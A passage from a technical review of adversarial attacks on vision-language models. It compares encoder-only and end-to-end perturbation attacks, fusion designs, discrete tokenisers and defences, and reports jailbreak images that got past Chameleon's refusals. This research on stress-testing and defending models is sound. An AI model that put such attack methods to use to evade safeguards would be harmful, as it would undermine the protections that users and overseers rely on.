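To score captions, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well each one matched the meaning of a human caption (scores are given here out of 100). The most robust model, a BLIP-2 model, fell from 77.3 to 56.1, and the least robust, MiniGPT-4, fell from 63.7 to 16.4. Both had Q-Formers and the same type of encoder. The BLIP-2 model's developers had trained its encoder and Q-Former on captions, whereas MiniGPT-4's developers trained only a single linear layer after a frozen Q-Former.

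Li and colleagues then compared three BLIP-2 models with and without the extra caption training, and each one held up better with it. The architecture was the same within each pair, so training alone can change how robust a model appears. The effect may be partly specific to the task, because the extra training used the same kind of captions as the test.

The second problem is the strength of the attack. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) also attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B through its encoder alone. Their main attack changes the direction of the feature vectors by minimising the cosine similarity between clean and altered vectors, instead of increasing the squared distance between them. They compared this measure with others on 500 images, using a perturbation budget of 4/255, half that of Zhang and colleagues.

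| What the attack maximises or minimises | Gradient runs through | VQA v2 score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 74.5 |
| Euclidean distance between features | encoder | 53.6 |
| Cosine similarity of features | encoder | 38.4 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence between features | encoder | 33.2 |
| Error of the answer | whole model | 25.3 |

Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine similarity raised the loss from 20.9 to 36.1 points with the same model, encoder and budget. Mei and colleagues suggest that a distance-based attack may concentrate its changes in a few dimensions that barely affect the connector. They describe cosine similarity as the best measure throughout, but in this test an attack using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions, did more harm.

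Zhang and colleagues' encoder attack maximised a squared Euclidean distance and lowered the same LLaVA model's score by only 8.0 points at twice the budget. Some of the remaining difference may be because they used 20 steps, compared with 100 here, and different test questions. The small losses they found are weak evidence of how LLaVA responds to a good attack.

End-to-end attacks lower scores more than the encoder attack does. The 25.3 in the table comes from an automated version of PGD that tries to increase the error in the model's answer. On TextVQA, a test of questions about text in images, a stronger combination of end-to-end attacks lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 37.1 to 0.0. The encoder attack lowered it to 10.1. Malik and colleagues reduced a comparable LLaVA's score to zero with end-to-end attacks at the same 8/255 budget that Zhang and colleagues used.

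The gap between 38.4 and 25.3 doesn't measure a weakness in the connector or the language model either, because the end-to-end attack also uses the question and the correct answer. It loses much of its advantage on a new task. When Mei and colleagues computed the end-to-end perturbation for captions and then asked the VQA v2 questions, the model scored 45.9. Their encoder attack isn't computed for a particular task, and its images lowered the score to 38.4 on the questions and to 7.1 out of 115.5 on captions. The end-to-end attack computed for captions lowered the caption score only to 13.1, so it must have failed to find perturbations within the same budget that do more harm.

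Mei and colleagues also ran their encoder attack on MiniGPT-4, at 8/255 with 100 steps. Its caption score fell from 94.0 to 10.0 according to their table, or to 13.7 according to their text. At the same budget and number of steps, LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 115.5 to 3.7, so the model with the MLP connector did no better under this attack than the one with the Q-Former.

### What encoder-only attacks prove

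More recent models fail in the same way. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four open models through their encoders, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 50 steps per image. Their untargeted attack pushes the features away from those of the original image, while their targeted attack pulls them towards those of another, randomly chosen image. They then used a small language model to check whether the one-sentence description had changed in meaning or matched the target.

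| Model | Encoder's share of weights | Untargeted success at 0.05 | Targeted success at 0.05 | Targeted success at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

The budgets are fractions of the full brightness range, so 0.05 is about 13/255 and 0.20 is 51/255. Even the smallest budget is well above the 8/255 that Zhang and colleagues used. The untargeted rates would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for random noise of the same size, since the judge may sometimes find a difference between two fair descriptions of the same picture.

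Targeted attacks succeeded between about 2 percent and 47 percent of the time, with the highest rate against Granite-Vision at a budget of 0.10. Zini and colleagues consider Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust to targeted attacks. However, the success rate against it did not rise when the budget quadrupled, which is a standard warning sign of a flaw in the attack.

Zini and colleagues also tried attacking all of Qwen2.5-VL end to end. That attack ran for more than 20 minutes without success, while the attack on the encoder alone succeeded in about 100 seconds. The end-to-end attack therefore failed because the search was hard, not because the connector or language model was robust.

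These studies show that an attacker who has access to the encoder can break a model without knowing anything about its connector. However, Zini and colleagues mention that some models give access only to vectors that have already passed through a projection module, so in those models the "encoder" attack may include part of the connector.

The encoder can also fail without a connector. Mei and colleagues attacked a smaller CLIP model that classified images by itself. Its average accuracy across twelve datasets fell from 58.8 to 7.3 percent at a perturbation limit of 4/255.

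None of this rules out the connector as the weak point, because an encoder-only attack still reaches the language model through it. The attack could succeed because the encoder's output is too damaged for any connector to help, or because the connector makes moderate damage worse, and the success rate would be the same either way. To distinguish the two, researchers could pass the same attacked features through a different connector and see whether the answers improve.

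Mei and colleagues prove that when a connector consists of a single matrix, a change in the encoder's features keeps at least $\sigma_{\min}$ times its length, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the matrix's smallest singular value. They put this value at about 0.597 for the connector in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but that connector has two layers, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it. Even for a single matrix, the proof shows only that the connector cannot erase the perturbation, and it doesn't determine the relative gain. Mei and colleagues also plotted the absolute change on each side of the connector and found that both grew with the budget, but this would happen whether the connector enlarged the perturbation, shrank it or left it in proportion.

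## Comparing ways of combining images and text

In tests from 2026, small perturbations broke models without a separate connector almost as thoroughly as they broke LLaVA. This suggests that the connector is not the general cause of the failures. The connector in LLaVA or InstructBLIP could still add a weakness of its own, but removing it would not make a model robust.

### Three designs

In LLaVA, the connector's visual tokens enter the language model once, at its input, in the same sequence as the words. In *Flamingo*, by contrast, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) froze a language model and inserted new layers between its existing ones.

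A frozen encoder first turns the image into a grid of features, and a module called the Perceiver Resampler condenses these into 64 vectors, much as a Q-Former does. The 64 vectors never join the sequence of words. Instead, each new layer applies cross-attention, as a Q-Former does, but with the word vectors in place of the learned queries:

$$y' = y + \tanh(\alpha)\,\mathrm{CrossAttention}(y, v)$$

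Here $y$ holds the word vectors, $v$ holds the visual vectors, and $\alpha$ is a trained number that starts at zero. Because $\tanh(0)=0$, the model initially behaves exactly like the original language model, and the image begins to affect the output only as training moves $\alpha$ away from zero.

Flamingo's resampler serves as its connector. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to vision-language models, groups the resampler and the cross-attention layers as "learned visual adapters". Studying such models can therefore test only the narrower idea that robustness problems come from placing visual tokens among the words.

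Early fusion removes the connector altogether. One network learns from image and text tokens together, from the start of its training. In Chameleon, an early-fusion model from Meta, an image tokeniser first computes a vector $h_i$ for each position in the picture. It then replaces that vector with the number of the nearest entry $e_k$ in a fixed list called a codebook:

$$q_i = \arg\min_k \|h_i - e_k\|_2$$

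According to *MoMa* (2024), which builds on Chameleon's design, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes 1,024 tokens drawn from a codebook of 8,192. The transformer processes these tokens the same way it processes text tokens. Chameleon was trained on about 10 trillion tokens of mixed images and text, so images did not have to be added to a finished language model. But it still relies on a separately trained network, the tokeniser, to convert images into tokens.

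Encoder-free models cut the image into patches, convert each patch's pixel values into a vector with a small trained layer, and leave all the visual processing to the main network. They would make the best control because they have neither a pretrained encoder nor a module that translates its features. If they failed as easily as LLaVA, the cause would have to be something more general about networks that read pixels. Attack tests of encoder-free models are hard to find. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that both read and generate images, notes that safety research on these models "remains limited".

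### Cross-attention does not protect

In Schlarmann and Hein's experiment, OpenFlamingo, an open model with Flamingo's cross-attention design, lost almost 90% of its caption score at a perturbation budget of only 1/255. It is harder to say whether cross-attention models or LLaVA fail more easily.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) compared LLaVA-1.5-13B with Llama 3.2 Vision, a Meta model that uses cross-attention. They attacked both models end to end on 500 questions from VQA v2.

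| Model | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.4 | 80.4 | 79.0 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 42.8 | 36.2 | 33.0 | 36.2 |

Measured as a share of its clean score, LLaVA's loss was smaller than Llama's. LLaVA lost 8 percent at a budget of 2/255 and 12 percent at 16/255, while Llama lost 15 percent at both. Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama held up better, particularly at larger budgets, because it lost fewer points, but Llama also started from a lower clean score.

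Neither ranking is very reliable. Llama's clean score was far below the 75.2 that Meta reports, which Fox and colleagues suspect was due to their own prompt format or image processing. Llama also did better at 16/255 than at 8/255, which suggests that the attack was weak. It took as few as five steps at the smallest budget. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B with up to two rounds of 100 steps, and its VQA v2 score fell from 76.7 to 7.7 at 2/255. The two models that Fox and colleagues compared also have different encoders and language models, so even a strong attack couldn't have isolated the effect of cross-attention.

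### Models that turn images into discrete tokens

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on models without an ordinary connector. One of its models, FuseLIP, is a true early-fusion design, in which a single network reads image and text tokens together, but it produces a vector for matching and classifying instead of a written answer. Another, UniTok-MLLM, joins an image tokeniser to LLaMA-2-7B and does write answers. It is a less clean control than FuseLIP because its language model had already learned from text alone, so new weights still have to make the image tokens usable.

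The table sets their results beside those of Wang and colleagues for LLaVA. Both groups used end-to-end attacks of similar strength.

| Model | Test | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VQA v2 | 76.7 | 7.7 | 1.5 |
| UniTok-MLLM | VQA v2 | 73.2 | 14.4 | 8.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | OK-VQA | 60.6 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| UniTok-MLLM | OK-VQA | 59.6 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| FuseLIP | Average of four classification and retrieval tests | 77.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 |

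UniTok-MLLM kept slightly more of its accuracy than LLaVA, but the difference is small compared with how much accuracy both lost, and it could come from any of the parts that differ between them. FuseLIP has no connector and still failed almost completely at 2/255, so this kind of failure does not require a connector.

All these models do have a pretrained image network, and two further results suggest that it is a source of the weakness. First, attacking the tokeniser alone, without using the correct answer, was often nearly as effective as attacking a whole image classifier end to end, although it was less effective at small budgets. Second, Bhagwatkar and colleagues restored much of the lost accuracy by retraining only the tokeniser's encoder to give nearly the same vectors for clean and attacked images. Under attack at 2/255, UniTok-MLLM's average over three question-answering tests rose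 from 10.0 to 47.1, while its average on clean images fell from 66.9 to 59.1. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* found that hardened encoders also recover part of LLaVA's accuracy.

A hardened tokeniser passes on a smaller disturbance, which would help even if a later part of the model magnified it. The repair therefore doesn't prove that the tokeniser was the only weak point.

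A matching decoder can turn discrete tokens back into a picture, which allows a check on their content that LLaVA does not. Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran an end-to-end attack on a classifier built on UniTok, aiming for a chosen wrong label. The decoded pictures still looked like the originals, and the classifier labelled them correctly, though it had mislabelled the attacked images they came from. In these examples, the tokens still held the picture's content, and the error arose in the classifier. When the attack instead pushed the tokeniser's vectors towards those of another image, the decoded pictures also looked more like that image. An attack can therefore succeed whether or not it destroys the information that the tokeniser passes on.

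### When rounding hides a weakness

Rounding each vector to the nearest codebook entry can erase a small change or enlarge it. Suppose there are only two entries, at 0 and 1. A perturbation that moves a vector from 0.30 to 0.40 disappears, because both values round to 0. One that moves a vector from 0.45 to 0.55 switches the token from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.1 becomes a change of 1.

In practice, even failed attacks on FuseLIP changed an average of about 125 of the image's 128 tokens. Bhagwatkar and colleagues infer that changing tokens is not enough to change the answer, perhaps because the model processes many of the replacements in nearly the same way as the originals.

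Rounding causes gradient masking, which can make a model look safer than it is. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves every token unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. To get a useful gradient, testers have to replace the rounding step with a smooth substitute when they compute it.

In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to imitate the output of Chameleon's tokeniser, then used them to search for images that would make the 7-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests. The model gave unsafe answers to 2.5 percent of the requests without an attack and to just over 70 percent with one, but the attacks were measured on a modified model in which the imitation replaced the real tokeniser. With the real tokeniser, images made using one network succeeded 47.5 percent of the time, and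 images made using the other never succeeded. Both tests used the same model and requests, so the second set of images failed because the network imitated the tokeniser poorly, not because the model was safe.

The experiment can't be compared with the tests that used a 2/255 limit, because Rando and colleagues let the image change without limit. It shows only that images could be used to get past Chameleon's refusals even though the model has no connector. The images didn't work on a larger Chameleon or on a LLaVA model, which could also mislead a tester who tried only images made for another model.

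One result suggests a possible benefit of sharing tokens. Rando and colleagues tested a defence called Circuit Breakers, which disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. Although the defence was trained only on text, image attacks succeeded at most 10 percent of the time, even when the researchers computed the images against the defended model. They did not run the same test on a model with a connector, so early fusion may not be the reason.

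### Teaching a model to discount one input

Ordinary training doesn't teach a model that combines several inputs to detect and ignore one that conflicts with the rest, though this is possible in principle. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) studied three tasks with three inputs each: recognising actions in kitchen videos from pictures, motion and sound; finding road users from a camera and two depth maps; and judging the sentiment of film reviews from video, audio and text. Attacking any one input ruined most of the results.

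Their remedy, called robust fusion, adds two parts to the model. The first is an odd-one-out network, which compares the features of all $k$ inputs and produces $k+1$ probabilities: one for each input being the attacked one, and one for none of them. The second is a set of $k+1$ small fusion networks. Each of the first $k$ leaves out a different input, and the last uses them all. The model then adds up their outputs, weighted by the probabilities:

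$$z_{\mathrm{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i\, e_i(z)$$

Here $z$ is the set of features, $e_i$ is the fusion network that leaves out input $i$, and $o_i$ is the probability that input $i$ was attacked. If the odd-one-out network gives the camera a probability of 0.9, the fusion network that leaves out the camera gets 90 percent of the weight.

Yang and colleagues left the feature-extraction networks unchanged and trained only the fusion parts, on clean and attacked inputs. They computed the attacks against the complete system, including the odd-one-out network. The last column below gives the score of an ordinary model built without the attacked input, which is roughly the best score a system could get by ignoring that input.

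| Task | Attacked input | Ordinary fusion, clean | Ordinary fusion, attacked | Robust fusion, attacked | Model without that input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | Pictures | 30.2 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Kitchen actions | Sound | 30.2 | 0.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| Finding cars | Camera | 93.5 | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Positive or negative review | Text | 79.8 | 39.5 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

Robust fusion came close to that ceiling and lost little or no accuracy on clean data. However, the image attacks used only ten steps of projected gradient descent, and stronger attacks might do more damage.

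Yang and colleagues also computed perturbations on classifiers that received only one input, then applied them to the combined model. The perturbations cut ordinary fusion's accuracy at recognizing kitchen actions to below 1 percent, even though the attacker knew nothing about how the model combined its inputs. This result is consistent with the success of encoder-only attacks on LLaVA.

Combining inputs earlier made video classifiers less robust in Yang and colleagues' preliminary tests. They gave two classifiers five frames and attacked one of them. A network that joined the frames at the start fell from 70.9 to 22.5 percent, while one that processed each frame separately and averaged the results fell only from 73.5 to 67.0 percent. They suggest that early mixing lets the attacked input affect how the network processes the clean ones. Their classifiers were far smaller and simpler than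 Chameleon, so the result only hints that early fusion itself could reduce robustness.

### One image and one question

Robust fusion depends on redundancy, or overlapping information between the inputs. The road data is highly redundant, since the camera alone scores 92.9 at finding cars and all three inputs together score 93.5. On this data, the odd-one-out network identified the attacked input at least 93 percent of the time. It was less reliable on the kitchen videos, at 73 to 89 percent. The inputs there overlap less, with the best single input scoring 19.0 against 30.2 for all three.

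When a user asks LLaVA about a photograph, the question repeats almost none of the information in the image. "What colour is the bus?" implies that there is a bus but not what colour it is. If an attack makes the model identify a red bus as blue, the image and the question are still consistent. Even when they conflict, the conflict doesn't show which is wrong, since users also ask about things that aren't in the picture. If the model discounted the image, it would have to guess from the question alone.

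The model could still check a photograph against a caption, the text around it on a web page, or other photographs of the same scene. It could also run two different encoders on the same picture, but this is weaker protection. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter only one source, whereas someone who controls the picture controls the input to both encoders and can search for a single perturbation that fools both.

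Tian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, changed how models combine image and text, without adding a check that the two agree. They studied ALBEF, TCL and BLIP, which match pictures with captions using cross-attention between words and image features. They suspected that function words such as "the" and "of" are easy for attackers to exploit, because these words are frequent and carry little meaning. Their method, function-word de-attention, computes the cross-attention a second time for the function words alone and subtracts the result from the ordinary cross-attention. They then fine-tuned the models as usual, without attacked images.

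Attack success fell by an average of 18 percent on ALBEF, 13 percent on TCL and 53 percent on BLIP, while retrieval accuracy fell by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 percent respectively. In tests with ALBEF on locating the object that a phrase describes, attack success fell by about 90 percent.

These are relative reductions, so a fall from 0.71 to 0.35 percent counts as a drop of about half. The improvement was also smaller against an adaptive attack, which masked the function words to get around the defence. At 4/255 on ALBEF, that attack still made the model match a picture to the wrong caption 75.8 percent of the time, compared with 80.9 percent without the defence. On TCL, the defence made the adaptive attack more successful in three of four comparisons.

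Much of the gain may come from subtracting attention itself rather than from choosing function words. When Tian and colleagues subtracted the attention of adjectives instead, attack success on ALBEF fell by 15 percent, compared with 23 percent for function words. The layers that combine image and text do seem to affect robustness, since the same subtraction in ALBEF's text encoder gave no overall improvement. Tian and colleagues did not try the method on models with a connector, such as LLaVA.

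*Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, tested whether the image or the text is easier to attack, using CLIP on memes that pair a picture with a caption. The task was to detect hateful memes, scored by F1, which combines the share of hateful memes that were flagged with the share of flagged memes that were hateful.

| Attacked input | F1, single-step attack | F1, projected gradient descent |
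|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Image | 64.0 | 62.3 |
| Text | 63.6 | 62.3 |
| Both | 62.6 | 61.1 |

Attacking the text did as much harm as attacking the image, and attacking both did only slightly more, so these figures do not support the abstract's claim that the image is consistently the weaker side. Retraining only the image encoder brought F1 under projected gradient descent to about 71.7, while retraining both encoders brought it to 71.4, despite the abstract's claim that full recovery requires retraining both. A fair comparison of image and text attacks would also need equal attack budgets, and there is no obvious way to equate a change in pixels with a change in words.

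## Reading what the connector passes on

An attack's success rate doesn't show what reached the language model, so researchers compare visual tokens with the vectors of known words, or test how much of the encoder's information they can recover from the connector's output. Many visual tokens from ordinary photographs carry readable content. In two models examined in 2026, most wrong answers about an object's colour, material or shape occurred even though the relevant information had passed through the connector. There is far less evidence about attacked images, and the most relevant study has serious flaws.

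### What a connector has to learn

The translation from image features to language-model input can be very simple. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) used a single matrix to connect an image encoder to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model trained only on text. They froze both models and trained only the matrix, using image captions. They tested three image encoders, CLIP, NF-ResNet and BEIT, which had been trained with captions, with category labels and with only images, respectively.

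| Encoder | Caption score (COCO) | Captions naming the right animal |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.9 | 59% |
| NF-ResNet | 36.2 | 43% |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 13% |
| NF-ResNet with random weights | 4.8 | 0.4% |

With CLIP, tuning the encoder and the language model as well as the matrix gave a caption score of 47.5, lower than tuning the matrix alone. When BEIT's captions named the wrong animal, it usually resembled the right one, so information about coarse visual properties did reach the language model. Fine-tuning BEIT to classify images raised its caption score to 51.0. In these tests, what the language model could describe depended mostly on the encoder.

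Training the connector further may not add much visual knowledge either. Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, adapted LLaVA-1.5 to four specialised tasks by training only its connector. They estimated how much relevant information the connector's output held by training a small separate classifier on it. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over each task's categories.

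| Task | Classifier, before | Classifier, after | LLaVA, before | LLaVA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf diseases | 57 | 41 | 11 | 22 |
| Textures | 64 | 47 | 19 | 45 |
| Skin diseases | 31 | 22 | 7 | 29 |
| Crisis photographs | 75 | 60 | 52 | 62 |

LLaVA improved on every task while the classifier got worse. Verma and colleagues conclude that the language model identifies the specialised features, even with its weights frozen. But on skin diseases, the adapted LLaVA scored 29 and the classifier scored 22 using the same vectors. The vectors must have held more information than the classifier could extract, so its falling score doesn't prove that the connector lost anything. The "before" columns are more informative, because they show that the unadapted connector already passed on enough for the classifier to score 57 on leaf diseases, when LLaVA scored 11.

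According to *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, the first training stage mainly moves visual tokens into a region of values the language model can process. In a small LLaVA-style model, training on 10 to 20 percent of the usual captions gave most of the benefit. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the researchers also calculated a connector without training it, by matching the average and spread of the visual features to those of the word vectors. After the usual instruction tuning, this model averaged 47.4 across 16 tests, compared with 48.0 for the standard recipe and 44.9 for a model whose connector started from random weights. Many different connectors therefore work about equally well on clean images, but they might not respond equally to attacks.

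### Three ways to look up a token

A visual token in LLaVA-1.5-7B is a list of 4,096 numbers with no word attached. A lookup finds words for it by scoring it against reference vectors that do have words, and returning the best matches:

$$\mathrm{match}(h)=\arg\max_j f(h, r_j)$$

Here $h$ is the visual token, $r_j$ is the reference vector for word $j$, and $f$ measures similarity. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) described the two existing lookups in these terms, added a third, and tested all three on 15 models.

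| Lookup | Reference vectors | Similarity | Readable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest word | The language model's input vector for each vocabulary entry | Cosine | 32% |
| Logit lens | Its output vector for each entry, which it uses to score possible next tokens | Dot product | 24% |
| LatentLens | Vectors that words take on inside the model, in 3 million captions | Cosine | 68% |

The percentages are averages over models and layers. To obtain them, the researchers showed GPT-5 each image with the patch outlined, along with the five best matches. A token counted as readable if any match described the patch, was conceptually related to it, or named something elsewhere in the image. This generous standard was the same for all three lookups, so leniency can't explain the gap between them. LatentLens did have one advantage because it supplied whole words, while the other two often return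 fragments.

The choice of reference vectors matters because a word has only one input vector but many vectors in context. "Bank" enters the language model as the same vector in sentences about rivers and about money, and the layers then change it to fit the sentence. A visual token, by contrast, already reflects its surroundings when it enters the model.

Suppose the input vectors are (1, 0) for "tower" and (0, 1) for "a", and a visual token from a picture of a tower is (0.5, 0.9). Its cosine similarity is 0.49 with "tower" and 0.87 with "a", so nearest-word lookup returns "a". Now suppose the middle layers turn "tower" in the caption "a stone tower with clocks" into (0.6, 0.8). The visual token's cosine similarity with that vector is 0.99, so LatentLens returns "tower" for the same token. A failed lookup may therefore mean that a token has no readable content, or only that the reference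 set lacks a vector of the right kind.

Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens leaving the connector were usually closest to word vectors from middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16. *Rethinking Projector Training* seems to conflict with this, since its calculated connector worked best when the target was the input vectors. But the advantage was small, with 102.3 percent of the standard score compared with 101.4 percent when the target was layer 8. That method also matched only the overall average and spread of the tokens, whereas LatentLens finds the nearest neighbours of each token.

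### What the lookups found

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, used nearest-word lookup under the name EmbedLens. They also grouped LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens by similarity, and found three kinds. Sink tokens are nearly identical from one image to the next. Some of them attract a large share of the language model's attention regardless of what the picture shows. Dead tokens also barely vary, lie far from the word vectors and attract little attention. The rest, about 60 percent, are alive tokens, which lie near the word vectors and carry the content specific to the image. Fan and colleagues tested the grouping by removing tokens before they reached the language model:

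| Tokens removed | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 52.7 |
| All sink tokens | 52.8 |
| All dead tokens (about 30%) | 53.7 |
| The same number, chosen at random from the others | 50.1 |

Removing the dead tokens did no harm and noticeably improved the model's ability to locate objects. The connector doesn't seem to be the source of this redundancy, because dead tokens separate from the others around layer 21 of CLIP's 24 layers, and one type of sink token already has an abnormally large vector in CLIP's last layer.

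A token can be alive without matching a recognisable word. Of the tokens covering a labelled object, only about 2 percent had the object's label among their five nearest words at the language model's input. The share rose to about 10 percent after the seventh layer. LatentLens found 55 to 62 percent of tokens readable on average for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. The reference vectors account for only part of this difference. The matching criteria also differed, as Fan and colleagues required the exact label, while Krojer and colleagues accepted anything related.

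The logit lens works best late in the language model. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied it to LLaVA-1.5 and found that visual tokens became more readable in later layers. The general view at the time, that the connector's output had no meaning when decoded through the vocabulary, was largely a result of this method. In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues built, the logit lens made fewer than 25 percent of tokens readable in the early layers, while LatentLens mostly reached 60 to 85 percent across all layers.

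The output vectors are used to predict the next token, so the logit lens can return a likely continuation instead of the patch's content. For a patch showing the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "es" or "potato". A separate problem appears in *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), where visual tokens from late layers (26 to 28) decoded as commas, "a" and "in". After the researchers removed a component common to text vectors, the same tokens decoded as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

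LatentLens has produced misleading results too. Krojer and colleagues first reported that only 33 to 35 percent of visual tokens were readable in two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In a November 2026 update, they traced the low figures to a few word vectors that were the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens, regardless of the image. Rescaling each dimension removed these "hubs" and raised the readable share to roughly 50 to 80 percent.

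*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) also suggests that visual tokens are meaningful early on, using a comparison that needs no word list. It compared the vector for "apple" with those for pictures of apples and oranges in Gemma 3 4B. Matching pairs were reliably more similar than mismatched pairs in early and late layers, but not in some middle ones.

None of these lookups shows whether the language model uses what a token contains. To test this, Neo and colleagues replaced the tokens covering an object, and those next to them, with an average visual token. Replacing about 33 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens this way removed the object from 72 percent of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Replacing a similar number of random tokens had less effect. Information about an object therefore stays largely in the tokens at and around its location, and the language model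 uses it.

### Changed neighbours and lost detail

In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li and colleagues applied their measures of neighbour overlap and reconstruction to three models: LLaVA; Idefics2, whose resampler condenses the image into 64 tokens; and Qwen2.5-VL, which merges each group of four patches. To test whether changed neighbours mattered, they also searched a collection of bird photographs for images of the same species, using the vectors from before and after the connector.

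| Model | Neighbours kept (of 100) | Same species in top five, before | Same species in top five, after | Reconstruction error (COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 40% | 21.8% | 17.2% | 0.087 |
| Idefics2 | 39% | 30.8% | 25.3% | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 11.7% | 26.4% | 1.069 |

On three other image collections, LLaVA and Idefics2 kept around half of an image's neighbours, and no model kept more than 62 percent. The bird search was less accurate after the connector in both LLaVA and Idefics2. Li and colleagues report a relative loss of 41.4 percent for LLaVA in their text, but the figures in their table give 21 percent. In Qwen2.5-VL, nearly all of an image's neighbours changed, yet the search became more than twice as good at finding the right species. The researchers suspect that Qwen's training, which also updated the encoder, led to images being arranged more meaningfully in the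 connector's output than in the encoder's.

Overlap also depends on the size of the collection. *Inverse-LLaVA* (2025) reports higher overlap for two versions of LLaVA, 74.6 and 68.6 percent, but these figures are for the ten nearest neighbours among only 100 examples. Two random orderings would share about 10 percent of their ten nearest neighbours in a collection that small, compared with 0.1 percent among 10,000 images.

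Li and colleagues used an MLP to reconstruct LLaVA's features and a transformer for the other two models, so LLaVA's much lower reconstruction error isn't fair evidence that its connector preserves far more detail. When they tried a transformer on LLaVA, its error on one dataset rose from 0.050 to 0.237, although the connector was the same. Qwen's result looks like a failure of the reconstruction network, because its error was 1.069 on all five datasets, and always guessing the average of the normalised features should give an error of about 1.

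Comparing images within one model avoids part of this problem. LLaVA's caption score averaged 74.0 on the quarter of COCO images with the highest reconstruction error and 87.0 on the quarter with the lowest. For Idefics2, the scores were 40.8 and 66.1. Across all images, the relationship between reconstruction error and caption score was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.08 for LLaVA and −0.21 for Idefics2, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. There was no relationship for Qwen. Cluttered images may be harder both to reconstruct and to describe, which could explain the results for LLaVA and Idefics2.

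The location of the reconstruction errors gives better evidence. On questions from blind and partially sighted people about their own photographs, LLaVA was less accurate when the error was high in the patches containing the answer, and slightly more accurate when it was high elsewhere. In one case, LLaVA read the fifth number in a picture as "18" when it was "8", and patches showing that number were among the ten with the highest error. This pattern is consistent with the connector losing relevant detail, though small print is also hard for the encoder and the language model.

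### Information that arrives but goes unused

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often errors occur because the information is missing. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 images. At every layer of the language model, they applied the logit lens to the tokens covering the object and recorded whether the right word, such as "red", ranked above the alternatives. They then used a small classifier to combine the layers' scores and judge whether the tokens held evidence of both the object and its attribute.

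They estimate that the evidence was present in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's. Since the classifier can be wrong, they also calculated a lower bound by making the evidence harder to see, for example by blurring the object:

$$\text{share of errors with evidence present}\;\ge\;1-\frac{P(\text{nothing found in the original})}{P(\text{nothing found in the degraded image})}$$

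If the classifier found nothing in 15 percent of errors before blurring and 70 percent after, the bound would be 1 − 15/70, or about 79 percent. The actual bounds were 77.5 percent for LLaVA and 61.0 percent for Qwen. They rest on the assumption that the classifier reports "nothing" at least as often when the evidence is absent as when the image is degraded.

Given this result, information lost in the connector can't explain most of these errors. The visual tokens come before the question in the sequence, and each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the question can't have put the answer into them. The language model could still have added a likely colour to the visual tokens from general knowledge, such as green for grass. But when Veikherman and colleagues increased the language model's attention to the object, they corrected errors twice as often where the classifier had found evidence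 as where it had not. The remaining errors could come from either the encoder or the connector.

### The same measurements on attacked images

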